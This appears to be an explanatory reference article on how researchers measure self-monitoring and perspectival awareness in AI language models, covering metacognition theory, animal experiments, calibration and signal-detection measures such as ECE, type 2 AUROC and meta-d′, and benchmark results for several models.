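# Measuring self-monitoring and perspectival awareness in AI systems

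## What it means to measure how a model reasons

An artificial intelligence (AI) system self-monitors when it keeps track of the state and reliability of its own reasoning. It has perspectival awareness when it treats its view as coming from a particular, limited position. Psychologists and animal behaviour researchers developed most of the ideas behind the tests for these capacities. Since about 2023, a growing number of researchers have applied those ideas to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, instead score whether answers are right or whether they are harmless.

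Suppose two models give identical answers to 100 questions, 80 right and 20 wrong, so an accuracy benchmark scores both at 80 percent. A user then asks each model to name the 25 answers it would rely on least, and rechecks those answers. The first model can do no better than pick at random, so the user finds about 5 errors and misses about 15. The second model's list contains 18 of the 20 wrong answers, so the user misses only 2.

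Correctness and harmlessness are first-order properties, which are properties of a model's answers about the world. The two models differ in a second-order epistemic property, which concerns how a model relates to its own beliefs and reasoning. As a working criterion, a property is second-order if it can vary while the model's answers to questions about the world stay fixed. The list of doubtful answers is also output, and it shows the difference between the models, but it doesn't count as an answer in this sense. Applying the criterion also takes some common sense, since the speed and length of replies can vary while the answers stay fixed, and neither has much to do with how a model relates to its beliefs.

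People show the same contrast. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that two people can be equally accurate on a task but differ markedly in how well their confidence tracks their accuracy. The contrast also matters in practice. Cacioli (2026) argues in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* that a less accurate model is often the more useful one if it flags its errors accurately.

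### Monitoring and control

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. The standard description, from Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), divides cognition into two levels. The object level does the task, such as recalling a name, and the meta-level contains a running model of the object level. Through monitoring, the meta-level receives information from the object level and updates its model. Through control, it starts, continues or stops something at the object level. The object level has no model of the meta-level. Two department chairmen who discuss their departments also exchange information, but neither is a meta-level because neither is above the other.

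A student revising for an exam goes through this loop many times an hour. She sets a standard of mastery, judges how well she knows an item (monitoring), and moves on once her judgment reaches the standard (control). In one experiment, Nelson and a colleague told people to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they later recalled 49 percent. That figure alone does not show whether monitoring or control failed, since people may have overrated their memory or may have stopped despite their doubts.

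Nelson and Narens treated monitoring as logically separate from control because control by itself yields no information. Either can exist without the other. They described a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. Cacioli applies this distinction to language models. A model monitors without control if it has information about which of its answers are wrong but commits to all of them anyway. It controls without monitoring if it applies a blanket policy, such as withdrawing every answer. In a coupled system, the withdrawals track the errors. Monitoring without control is hard to establish from outside, because a model that stands by every answer may have a signal of its errors and not use it, or may have no such signal. Distinguishing the two requires a second measurement, such as the model's confidence.

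Monitoring can also be retrospective, judging an answer already given, or prospective, predicting later performance. Nelson and Narens distinguished several prospective judgments in people, including how easy an item will be to learn, how well they have learned it, and whether they know something they cannot currently recall. These judgments did not correlate highly with each other. If monitoring consists of several abilities in humans, researchers need to justify using a single score for it in a language model.

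### Origins in tests of people and animals

Experiments on metacognition began before the term existed. In 1965 Josef Hart showed that people's feeling of knowing an answer they cannot retrieve reliably predicts whether they will remember it. The child psychologist John Flavell coined "metacognition" in the 1970s, by analogy with "metalanguage". According to the encyclopedia article *Metacognition* (Proust, 2025), Flavell considered it a branch of social cognition, because monitoring yourself requires the ability to attribute mental states to yourself, which children begin to do at about five. In a rival tradition, which goes back to a 1960 book by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, self-monitoring requires only a feedback loop that compares the current state with the goal and acts on the difference.

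Animals cannot report on themselves, so studies of their self-monitoring rely on behavior. Hampton showed rhesus macaques a picture, made them wait, and then tested whether they could pick it out from others. On some trials a monkey could decline the test and take a less preferred food instead. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an Arctic fox that reviews this work, reports that the monkeys declined more often after long delays, when their memory was worse. They were also right more often on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take, according to the review *Towards a comparative science of emotion*. The forced tests matter because a monkey that declined at random would score the same on both kinds. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that in later experiments monkeys also tended to decline when the researchers had shown no picture to remember.

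Kornell, Son and Terrace had monkeys bet on their own answers. After each answer, a monkey chose between two icons. One gave a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, and the other gave a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after correct answers than after errors.

Sceptics replied that the monkeys might have learned, from reward on each trial, to avoid certain stimuli. Computer simulations supported this objection by showing that a simple associative learner produced the same response profiles as a metacognitive one. Researchers then redesigned the tests to separate the primary task from the second response that regulates it. Proust reports a stronger consensus since then that many of these animals have procedural metacognition, which is the ability to evaluate their own performance from past outcomes without beliefs about their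 own minds. Peter Carruthers and some other philosophers still don't call this metacognition, because they hold that uncertainty is metacognitive only when the creature represents it in a judgment about itself. Almost the same dispute now arises about language models, since a model might also respond usefully to its own uncertainty without representing that uncertainty as its own.

### Two senses of perspectival awareness

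A system could judge its own errors well and still be confused about its position. Part of that position consists of facts about which system it is, when it is running, and in what setting. Knowing these facts is self-location, which much of the literature discusses as part of situational awareness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives an example from a set of tests by Laine and colleagues, in which the model must respond in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. General knowledge about AI is not enough for this, because a model might recite the developer, release date and typical uses of a named system without applying any of it to itself. Two models could therefore agree on every third-person question about that system while only one of them switched to German. A single item of this kind is weak evidence, though, because developers routinely train models to describe themselves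 as AI, and the switch may reflect little more than that training.

The other sense of perspectival awareness is treating one's view as one among several. Suppose two models conclude from a disputed drug trial that the drug works. One is less confident because it has seen only the published summary, and it lowers its confidence further when it learns that specialists with the full data disagree.

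Measuring perspectival awareness means testing whether a model's confidence changes with the quality of the disagreement, more for a well-informed critic than for a loud one. The ability to describe what other people think is not enough. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) classes the interpretation of others' mental states as social awareness, and a model can be good at this while giving the views it describes no weight. The same is true of a model that adds "others may disagree" to every reply. Giving way whenever a user objects is not enough either.

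These are all functional questions about what information a system has about itself and how it uses that information. They are separate from whether a model has experiences. Li and colleagues and *Just aware enough* (2026) both propose studying awareness as a testable capacity, partly so that researchers can make progress without first settling the question of consciousness.

### Inferring a process from behaviour

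A benchmark records a model's inputs and outputs. That is enough to measure what *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) classes as behavioural properties, but cognitive properties, in the same scheme, require either access to the internal processes behind a decision or a justified inference about them. Second-order properties are mostly cognitive, so measuring them with a benchmark depends on how good that inference is. Psychologists call this problem construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no clear definition of metacognition for language models, and many papers that use the word simply for having a model review and revise its output.

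The same behaviour can have different sources. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) trained language models to predict their own accuracy and then examined what they had learned. The models' confidence reflected both output consistency, meaning how strongly a model's beliefs concentrate on one answer option, and third-person knowledge of how well the model does in familiar domains, which an outsider could also get from its past results. Either signal can make confidence rise and fall with accuracy on familiar questions, but only consistency carries over to unfamiliar ones. Even then, a model can settle firmly on a wrong answer. Human confidence may have a similar basis. The paper cites Caziot and Mamassian, who found that people's confidence in perceptual judgments follows self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

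Singh and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that no behavioural test can by itself establish introspection in the full sense. They reserve that term for second-order computation, which takes a representation of the system's own states as its input. They point out that a language model computes everything from hidden states, the internal numerical values between its input and its output. When a model labels a film review as positive, it reads the label off its hidden states, and nobody calls that introspection. If the label instead describes the hidden states themselves, and an outsider could not work it out from the text, the task looks introspective to the outsider, who cannot see those states. But the model may be doing the same sort of computation as when it labels the review.

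The evidence for a separate monitoring process in humans comes from the brain as well as from behaviour. Disrupting certain prefrontal regions can impair people's confidence judgments without impairing their task performance. Singh and colleagues ask for comparable evidence in models, such as an intervention that selectively disrupts the internal representation behind a model's reports about itself.

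Their argument holds against claims about mechanism, but it is weaker against the more modest claim that one model can sort its right answers from its wrong ones and another cannot. The user with 25 answers to recheck benefits equally whether the sorting comes from a dedicated monitoring process or from a cue such as how familiar the question looks, at least until the questions change and the cue stops working. The working criterion concerns the modest claim, since it identifies a difference between models and leaves open what produces it. Behavioural tests can narrow down the causes by adding controls, as the animal researchers did, but each control rules out only explanations that somebody has thought of.

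### Four kinds of evidence

The oldest method compares confidence with correctness. A model answers a question and then rates its confidence in the answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) calls these steps Type 1 and Type 2 processing. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. It differs from calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that sensitivity rises with task performance, so a model can look better at monitoring itself just because it is better at the task. Metacognitive efficiency corrects for this by measuring sensitivity relative to what the model's performance would allow, but it doesn't identify the source of the confidence.

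A model can state any confidence without consequence, which is one reason to make it choose instead. Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* follows animal research in avoiding self-reports, and tests whether models can use knowledge of their internal states strategically. The two models from the beginning illustrate the logic. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and a withdrawn one scores 0. The first model does best by keeping every answer, for 80 − 60 = 20 points, because withdrawing at random only lowers its expected score. The second model withdraws its 25 doubtful answers and keeps 73 right and 2 wrong, for 73 − 6 = 67 points. To score that much higher, it needs some information about which answers are wrong. That information may still come from the look of the question, and a low score may reflect poor control even when monitoring is sound. The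 number of refusals alone is weak evidence of self-monitoring because general caution can also produce them, as Cacioli points out about models that decline questions or ask for hints.

A researcher with access to a model's internals can also change its state. The usual technique, concept injection, adds a pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as "sushi", to the hidden states while the model runs. The researcher then tests whether the model can detect the change. Self-reports are otherwise hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), the researchers either alter the hidden states at one position or leave them alone, while keeping the visible candidate text the same. The model must report the position or answer "none". The design tests accuracy, because the researchers know what they changed, and grounding,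 the requirement that the report depend causally on the state it describes. The study offers only indirect evidence for a third requirement, that the report arise from a representation of the state. Detecting that something is wrong is also less demanding than recognizing that the disturbance is inside oneself.

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A judge can score it for signs that the model is checking a step, admitting a gap or considering how the question looks to someone else. In *measuring ai self awareness*, FutureSearch used an AI agent to rank how prominent ten habits of good human forecasters were in the written rationales for 1,367 forecasting questions. Three habits to do with "unknown unknowns", roughly the considerations a forecaster has not thought of, most distinguished the best forecaster from the rest. FutureSearch says it does not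 know whether the link is causal. Traces offer more detail than a confidence rating or a bet, but they are also the easiest of the four measures to misread, because a judge scores how the reasoning reads and the text need not match the process that produced the answer. Singh and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson, who showed in 1977 that people, too, often explain their own behaviour by causes that had nothing to do with it.

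## What accuracy, calibration and safety scores leave out

### Accuracy

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and declined 1 percent. The gpt-5-thinking-mini model answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined 52 percent. Their accuracy is almost the same, with o4-mini slightly ahead, because accuracy does not distinguish wrong answers from admissions of ignorance.

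These figures suggest, but don't establish, that gpt-5-thinking-mini monitors itself. It was right on 46 percent of the questions it attempted. It may have declined the questions it would have got wrong, or it may have declined at random and know more than o4-mini. Making it answer the questions it declined would show which is true, as the forced tests did with the monkeys.

Accuracy scoring may also discourage models from showing doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that if a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, any guess that might be right has a better expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which is 3 points when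 *t* is 75 percent. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is then *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*). This is better than the 0 points for "I don't know" only if *p* is above *t*.

Some benchmarks already separate errors from refusals. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 percent, but its net score of 67 implies that it answers about 12 percent of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it doesn't get right. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 percent.

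The small model LFM3-1.7B is next, at 8 percent. A low rate can be easy to achieve, since a model that declined every question would score 0 percent without monitoring anything. OpenAI notes that a small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some ability has to assess whether it can answer.

### Calibration

Calibration scores use a model's confidence as well as its answers. The standard one is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

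$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *M* the number of bins, and |*B*ₘ| the number of answers in bin *m*. An ECE of 0 means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin.

Type 2 AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures metacognitive sensitivity. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that the right answer has the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. The curve plots the share of right answers above each possible confidence cutoff against the share of wrong answers above it.

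Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 questions right. Model A assigns 70 percent confidence to every answer, while Model B assigns 95 percent to all its right answers and 40 percent to all its wrong ones.

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 95% | 70 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| B | 40% | 30 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.120 |

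Model A has an ECE of 0 and Model B has an ECE of 0.155. There are 70 × 30 = 2,100 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. Model A gives both answers the same confidence in every pair, for an AUROC of 0.5, while Model B always gives the right answer higher confidence, for an AUROC of 1.

Model A is better calibrated but shows no self-monitoring. Anyone who knew its past results could attach "70 percent" to each answer without asking it. Model B's numbers are inaccurate, but a user can see from them exactly which 30 answers to recheck. The user can also correct them easily after checking a sample, by reading "95" as 100 and "40" as 0, which brings the ECE down to 0. Relabelling can't make Model A's confidence more informative, because the model gives every answer the same number.

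Real models can resemble Model B. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found models with high ECE whose confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones well. On easy tests, models like A can get a good ECE. A model that gets 96 percent of answers right and always reports 98 percent confidence has an ECE of only 0.02.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If a single bin holds all of Model B's answers, their average confidence is 78.5 percent and 70 percent of them are right, so Model B's ECE falls from 0.155 to 0.085 even though the model hasn't changed.

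The Brier score avoids the binning problem. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Model A scores 0.21 and Model B about 0.05, so the score correctly ranks Model B higher. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy. A model that gets 95 of 100 questions right and always outputs 95 percent confidence scores 0.0475, slightly better than Model B, even though it does no more self-monitoring than Model A.

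In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) want every benchmark to report calibration. They found no calibration results in the public reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it ignores the actual confidence values. This criticism is fair when a user sees only one answer. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) imagine someone who states 100 percent confidence in every right answer and 99 percent in every wrong one. This person's AUROC is perfect, but a user who sees only one of the wrong answers, stated with 99 percent confidence, will be badly misled.

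A model can be perfectly calibrated without flagging its errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare two models that are each right 90 percent of the time, one of which flags its errors, and call the difference calibration. But their own example of a perfectly calibrated model gives every answer 70 percent confidence, so it doesn't flag any errors.

When AUROC is used to measure sensitivity, it tends to rise with task performance. Servajean and Servajean therefore prefer meta-d′, which psychologists developed to correct for this.

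### Safety

Many safety benchmarks give a model dangerous requests and score the content of its replies. These scores do not measure whether the model can recognize the risk when asked to check for it. *Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) tested this using adversarial requests of the kind that draw unsafe replies from reasoning models. Each model saw the request again, together with its own reasoning, and was asked to look for safety risks. The models identified the risk in 44.79 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and the set of requests. Two models with equally unsafe replies could therefore differ widely in how often they recognize the problem on a second look, and adding a self-check would be more likely to help the one that recognizes it more often. The recognition rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a model that called every request risky would score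 100 percent. Asking for a safety check also strongly hints that something is wrong.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, audited what alignment benchmarks score. They began with ten influential benchmarks and one test of AI judges, then added five more, including SafetyBench, a set of safety questions. Two trained coders, neither of them an author, rated each benchmark on eight dimensions of how a model works with its user. A 0 meant that the benchmark did not score the dimension, a 1 that it did so partially or incidentally, and a 2 that it measured it explicitly. The coders agreed on 120 of 128 ratings, for a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.87. Adding up their final ratings gives these counts:

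| Dimension | What the benchmark would have to score | Rated 1 or 2 (of 16) | Rated 2 (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification handling | Clarifying an unclear request | 6 | 1 |
| Process steerability | User control over how the model reaches its answer | 1 | 0 |
| Verification support | Helping the user check the answer | 0 | 0 |
| Context retention | Keeping track of earlier turns | 7 | 4 |
| Grounding | Building and repairing shared understanding | 6 | 2 |
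| Repair burden | Who notices and corrects misunderstandings | 2 | 1 |
| Personalization | Adapting to a particular user | 2 | 1 |
| Workflow realism | Working under realistic policies and oversight | 11 | 1 |

No benchmark got credit for verification support, which includes telling users about uncertainties and assumptions. Only τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that use tools, got credit for steerability, with a score of 1. SafetyBench got a 1 for workflow realism and 0 for everything else. Written reasoning did not count towards steerability or verification support, because users cannot steer it and none of the benchmarks tests whether it helps them check the answer.

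The zero for verification support depends on one disputed rating. One coder gave HELM, a broad suite of model tests, a 1 for its explanation metrics. The other gave it a 0 because those metrics serve researchers rather than users, and the audit used the stricter rating. The rubric assesses what users receive, so it covers self-monitoring only indirectly. To flag its doubtful claims usefully, a model needs some information about which claims are doubtful, but it could have that information without reporting it. The sample also contains no benchmark devoted to confidence, so the audit describes mainstream evaluation rather than the specialist tests that this reference covers.

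A follow-up experiment suggests that models differ in the property these scores leave out. Vishwarupe and colleagues instructed three models to state their uncertainty and assumptions and to offer ways to check the answer. Compared with a plain chatbot prompt, this raised Claude Opus 4.7's average rating for verification support from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum, but left GPT-4o at 0.33. Across all the prompts they tried, Claude offered nearly as much support when the user had already supplied the full context as when important details were missing (0.75 against 0.79). Its support therefore seems to be more a default than a response to uncertainty about the particular case.

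### The theory inside a benchmark

*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) suggests why gaps like these persist. Benchmark designers must decide what counts as evidence of a capability, and that decision commits them to a theory of what the capability is. Developers then optimize for the score, and researchers gradually come to equate the capability with whatever the benchmark measures. *Theory Trace Card* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of social ability and asks designers to write down their theory.

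Kalaitzidis proposes a procedure for designers to find the problem before they build a benchmark. They state the capability, identify the theory behind it, work out what mechanism a system would need to have it, and check whether the benchmark can distinguish such a system from one that uses a simpler substitute. A benchmark fails if a system can pass it without the required mechanism.

ECE fails as a test of self-monitoring because Model A passes it. AUROC excludes Model A but also fails, because a model that is merely more confident when a question looks familiar can still score well. The standard is so strict that perhaps no single behavioural test could meet it. Singh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about introspection. The standard is more useful for comparing tests, since it shows which substitutes each one rules out. Kalaitzidis worked through the procedure only for a proposal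 about machines that learn autonomously, and has not yet shown that benchmarks designed this way work better.

Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, object to what they call a "capability-first" approach to AI, which puts accuracy, fluency, planning and task completion at the centre and treats uncertainty monitoring and self-correction as extras to add later. They argue that a system also has to manage its own activity, for example by deciding when it has enough evidence, when to seek more and when to withhold an answer. In their loan example, a system tells a rejected applicant what increase in income would have reversed the decision. The advice may describe the system's rule correctly but be impossible to follow, so the system must also judge whether to give, qualify or withhold it.

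Ji and colleagues count monitoring as metacognitive only if the system can use the result to guide what it does next. Model B's "40 percent" would not qualify if nothing could act on it. Nelson and Narens allowed for monitoring without control, and their usage is better for testing because it separates failing to notice errors from failing to act on them. Still, Ji and colleagues identify a real gap, since neither ECE nor AUROC measures what happens after the model has stated its confidence. They call for benchmarks that test both task performance and how a system manages it. Their paper presents no experiments, and a defender of the capability-first view could answer that useful self-monitoring will show up in better task results anyway.

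### Are good outputs enough?

That answer is part of a more general objection that the form of the reasoning does not matter if the outputs are good. People want correct answers, working code and safe advice. Regulators approve drugs on trial results even when nobody knows how the drugs work. Two models that produced the same outputs in every situation would be equally useful and equally dangerous, however they arrived at them. Scoring the form might even do harm, since developers could train models to sound reflective, and a model that reaches the right answer by an unfamiliar route might lose points. Servajean and Servajean take this view of confidence ratings, writing that for managing risk "what matters is merely the outcome", such as whether the ratings predict which answers are right.

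Their version of the objection is compatible with measuring second-order properties, because confidence ratings and refusals are also outputs. By that standard, Models A and B differ in their outputs, and the difference matters to users. This version excludes only the question of which process produced the outputs.

The main reason to look beyond a model's outputs is that nobody has seen them in every situation. The evidence that they are good comes from answers somebody has checked, but people often use models because they don't have the answer. Two models with the same record may behave differently on new kinds of question. If the way they reason helps predict which one will fail, it matters even to someone who cares only about outputs. Similarly, knowing how a drug works helps a doctor treat a patient unlike anyone in the trial.

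To test whether the form of reasoning has this predictive value, researchers would need models with matching accuracy, calibration and safety scores on questions whose answers have already been checked. They would measure how the models reason and predict how well each will do on a different kind of question, recording the predictions before anyone knows the answers. Forecasting questions and experiments still under way would suit this. The predictions would then have to beat those based on the ordinary scores and on simple cues such as the length of the reasoning. Kalaitzidis accepts a similar condition for his own framework, saying researchers should reject it if standard benchmarks predict behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well. It would also help to change how a model reasons and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted, because general ability might otherwise explain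 both the reasoning and the behaviour.

The evidence so far is suggestive but indirect. *SafeRBench* (2025), which scores reasoning traces as well as replies, found a correlation of about −0.95 between how well a model recognizes harmful intent in its trace and how risky its answer is. This very strong correlation comes from answers the researchers had already scored, and anyone who can score the answer has less need of the trace. FutureSearch's study of forecasters used suitable questions, but it looked for habits that distinguished a forecaster already known to be the best.

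The closest support comes from the experiment described earlier, in which models learned to predict their own accuracy from two signals, only one of which remained useful on unfamiliar questions. Someone who knew which signal a model relied on could therefore have predicted where its confidence would stop being informative, even though its results on familiar questions did not show this.

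## Confidence that separates right answers from wrong

A model can raise its type 2 AUROC just by getting better at the task. Psychologists address this with signal detection theory, which describes how an observer turns uncertain evidence into a decision. The theory yields one number for how well the observer does the task and another, in the same units, for how well the observer's confidence tracks its success.

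### Hits, false alarms and d′

Suppose someone deletes the word "the" from half of a set of sentences, and a model has to say which sentences have changed. Reporting a real deletion is a hit, and overlooking one is a miss. Reporting a deletion in an intact sentence is a false alarm, and calling an intact sentence intact is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of altered sentences the model flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of intact sentences it flags.

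The hit rate means little alone, because a model that flagged every sentence would catch every deletion. The measure d′ ("d-prime") therefore combines both rates:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal distribution (the bell curve), measured in standard deviations from the mean. About 84 percent of the curve lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. A model with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false alarm rate of 0.16 therefore has a d′ of about 2. A model that flags altered and intact sentences equally often has a d′ of 0.

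The formula assumes that each sentence gives the model some amount of evidence that a word is missing. The amounts follow one bell curve for intact sentences and another, with a higher mean, for altered sentences. The model reports a deletion whenever the evidence passes a fixed point, called the criterion. d′ is the distance between the means of the two curves, measured in standard deviations.

The criterion can move without changing d′. If the model above lowers its criterion by half a standard deviation, its hit rate rises to 0.93 and its false alarm rate to 0.31. Its accuracy falls from 84 to 81 percent, but its d′ is still 2, because it has the same evidence as before and now reports a deletion when that evidence is weaker.

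### Why skill at the task inflates sensitivity

Suppose the model also rates its confidence. An ideal observer bases this rating on the same evidence as its answer, with no information lost in between, and is more confident the further the evidence lies from the criterion.

Two ideal observers have d′ values of 1 and 2, and each has its criterion midway between the two evidence distributions. If their confidence counts as high when the evidence lies more than one standard deviation from the criterion, the first observer is highly confident in 45 percent of its right answers and 22 percent of its wrong ones. The second is highly confident in 59 percent of its right answers and 14 percent of its wrong ones. If confidence can take any value, their type 2 AUROCs are about 0.66 and 0.80.

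Both observers monitor themselves perfectly, but the second scores higher because its curves lie further apart. Most of its right answers therefore rest on strong evidence, while its errors mostly come from evidence that barely crossed the criterion. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, a study of people, points out that this effect can create the false appearance of a general ability to monitor oneself, because those who do well on one task also do well on another.

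### Building meta-d′

The measure meta-d′ corrects for this. Researchers obtain it in four steps:

1. The model answers many two-choice questions and rates its confidence in each answer.
2. The researchers compute d′ and the criterion from the answers alone.
3. They count how often the model gave each rating to its right answers and to its wrong ones.
4. For any d′, the theory predicts the ratings an ideal observer would give. The researchers find the d′ whose predictions best fit the real ratings, keeping the criterion in the same position relative to d′. This value is meta-d′.

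Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's ratings. Dividing it by the model's actual d′ gives metacognitive efficiency, often called the M-ratio. A ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers, and a ratio of 0 means they carry no information about correctness. The ratio can exceed 1 if the model gains evidence between answering and rating.

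Suppose Model C has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.2, for a ratio of 0.6, while Model D has a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 1, for a ratio of 1. Model D is worse at the task but makes fuller use of the evidence it has. AUROC ranks Model C higher, at about 0.69 compared with 0.66 for Model D. Model C is still the better one to rely on, because it is right more often and its confidence separates its errors from its right answers slightly better. Its lower ratio shows that its confidence could improve a lot without any improvement at the task.

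The calculation assumes that the task offers two choices, that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, and that answers and ratings draw on the same kind of evidence. Even when these assumptions are reasonable, the correction is imperfect. In *Measuring metacognitive performance*, Guggenmos (2021) found that the ratio still depends weakly on task performance and varies a lot when the same people take a test twice with the usual number of questions. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) compared the ratio with many alternatives and found none that clearly outperformed it. The unreliability should be less of a problem for language models, because a researcher can easily collect 10,000 answers from one model.

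### Three models on three two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks: judging whether a passage was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a sentence was missing a "the". The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model answered 20,000 items in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others, with every item in a new conversation.

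| Task | Model | d′ | meta-d′ | Ratio | Type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
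| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Every ratio was below 1, so all three models lost some information between answering and rating. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 across the tasks, and the differences were not significant. Its AUROC varied more, between 0.73 and 0.87, but that doesn't by itself show that it monitors itself much better on some tasks than on others. Mistral's ratio fell from 0.90 on the first task to 0.69 on the last, so a ratio from one task may not hold for another.

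The two measures can rank the same two results in opposite order. DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Servajean and Servajean attribute this to the difference in d′, and across the whole table AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9. The rating scale may also have contributed. The models used all five ratings only on the first task. When a model uses few ratings, many pairs of right and wrong answers tie, which lowers AUROC.

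### Measures for open questions

Most questions people ask a chatbot have more than two possible answers. An open question such as "Which city does David Soul come from?" doesn't involve two kinds of stimulus to tell apart, so d′ has no obvious meaning. Some researchers treat right and wrong answers as the two kinds instead. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, objects that d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces their ratio towards 1 whatever the model's efficiency. He used the ratio in an earlier version of the paper but has since dropped it.

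A simpler substitute is type 2 d′, which applies the d′ formula to confidence directly. A hit is now a right answer that the model was confident about, and a false alarm is a wrong answer that it was confident about:

$$d'_{\text{type 2}} = z(P(\text{confident} \mid \text{right})) - z(P(\text{confident} \mid \text{wrong}))$$

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* used this measure with TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. Each model answered a question in one conversation and, in a separate one, answered yes or no when asked whether it knew the answer. The yes-or-no answers matched whether the model got the question right on 91 percent of questions for Gemini 3 Flash and 82 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Gemini got 93 percent of the questions right and nearly always answered yes. The reported figures imply that it answered yes for 97 percent of the questions it got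 right and 88 percent of those it got wrong, which gives a type 2 d′ of 0.68. For Claude, the rates were 84 and 53 percent, which gives a type 2 d′ of 0.95.

Type 2 d′ corrects for a general tendency to say yes, but not for skill at the task. The two ideal observers described earlier would score about 0.65 and 1.30, although neither loses any information.

The other substitute comes from information theory. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed meta-I, the amount by which knowing a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right. Cacioli divides this by the uncertainty there was to begin with:

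$$\text{normalised meta-}I = \frac{H(\text{correct}) - H(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

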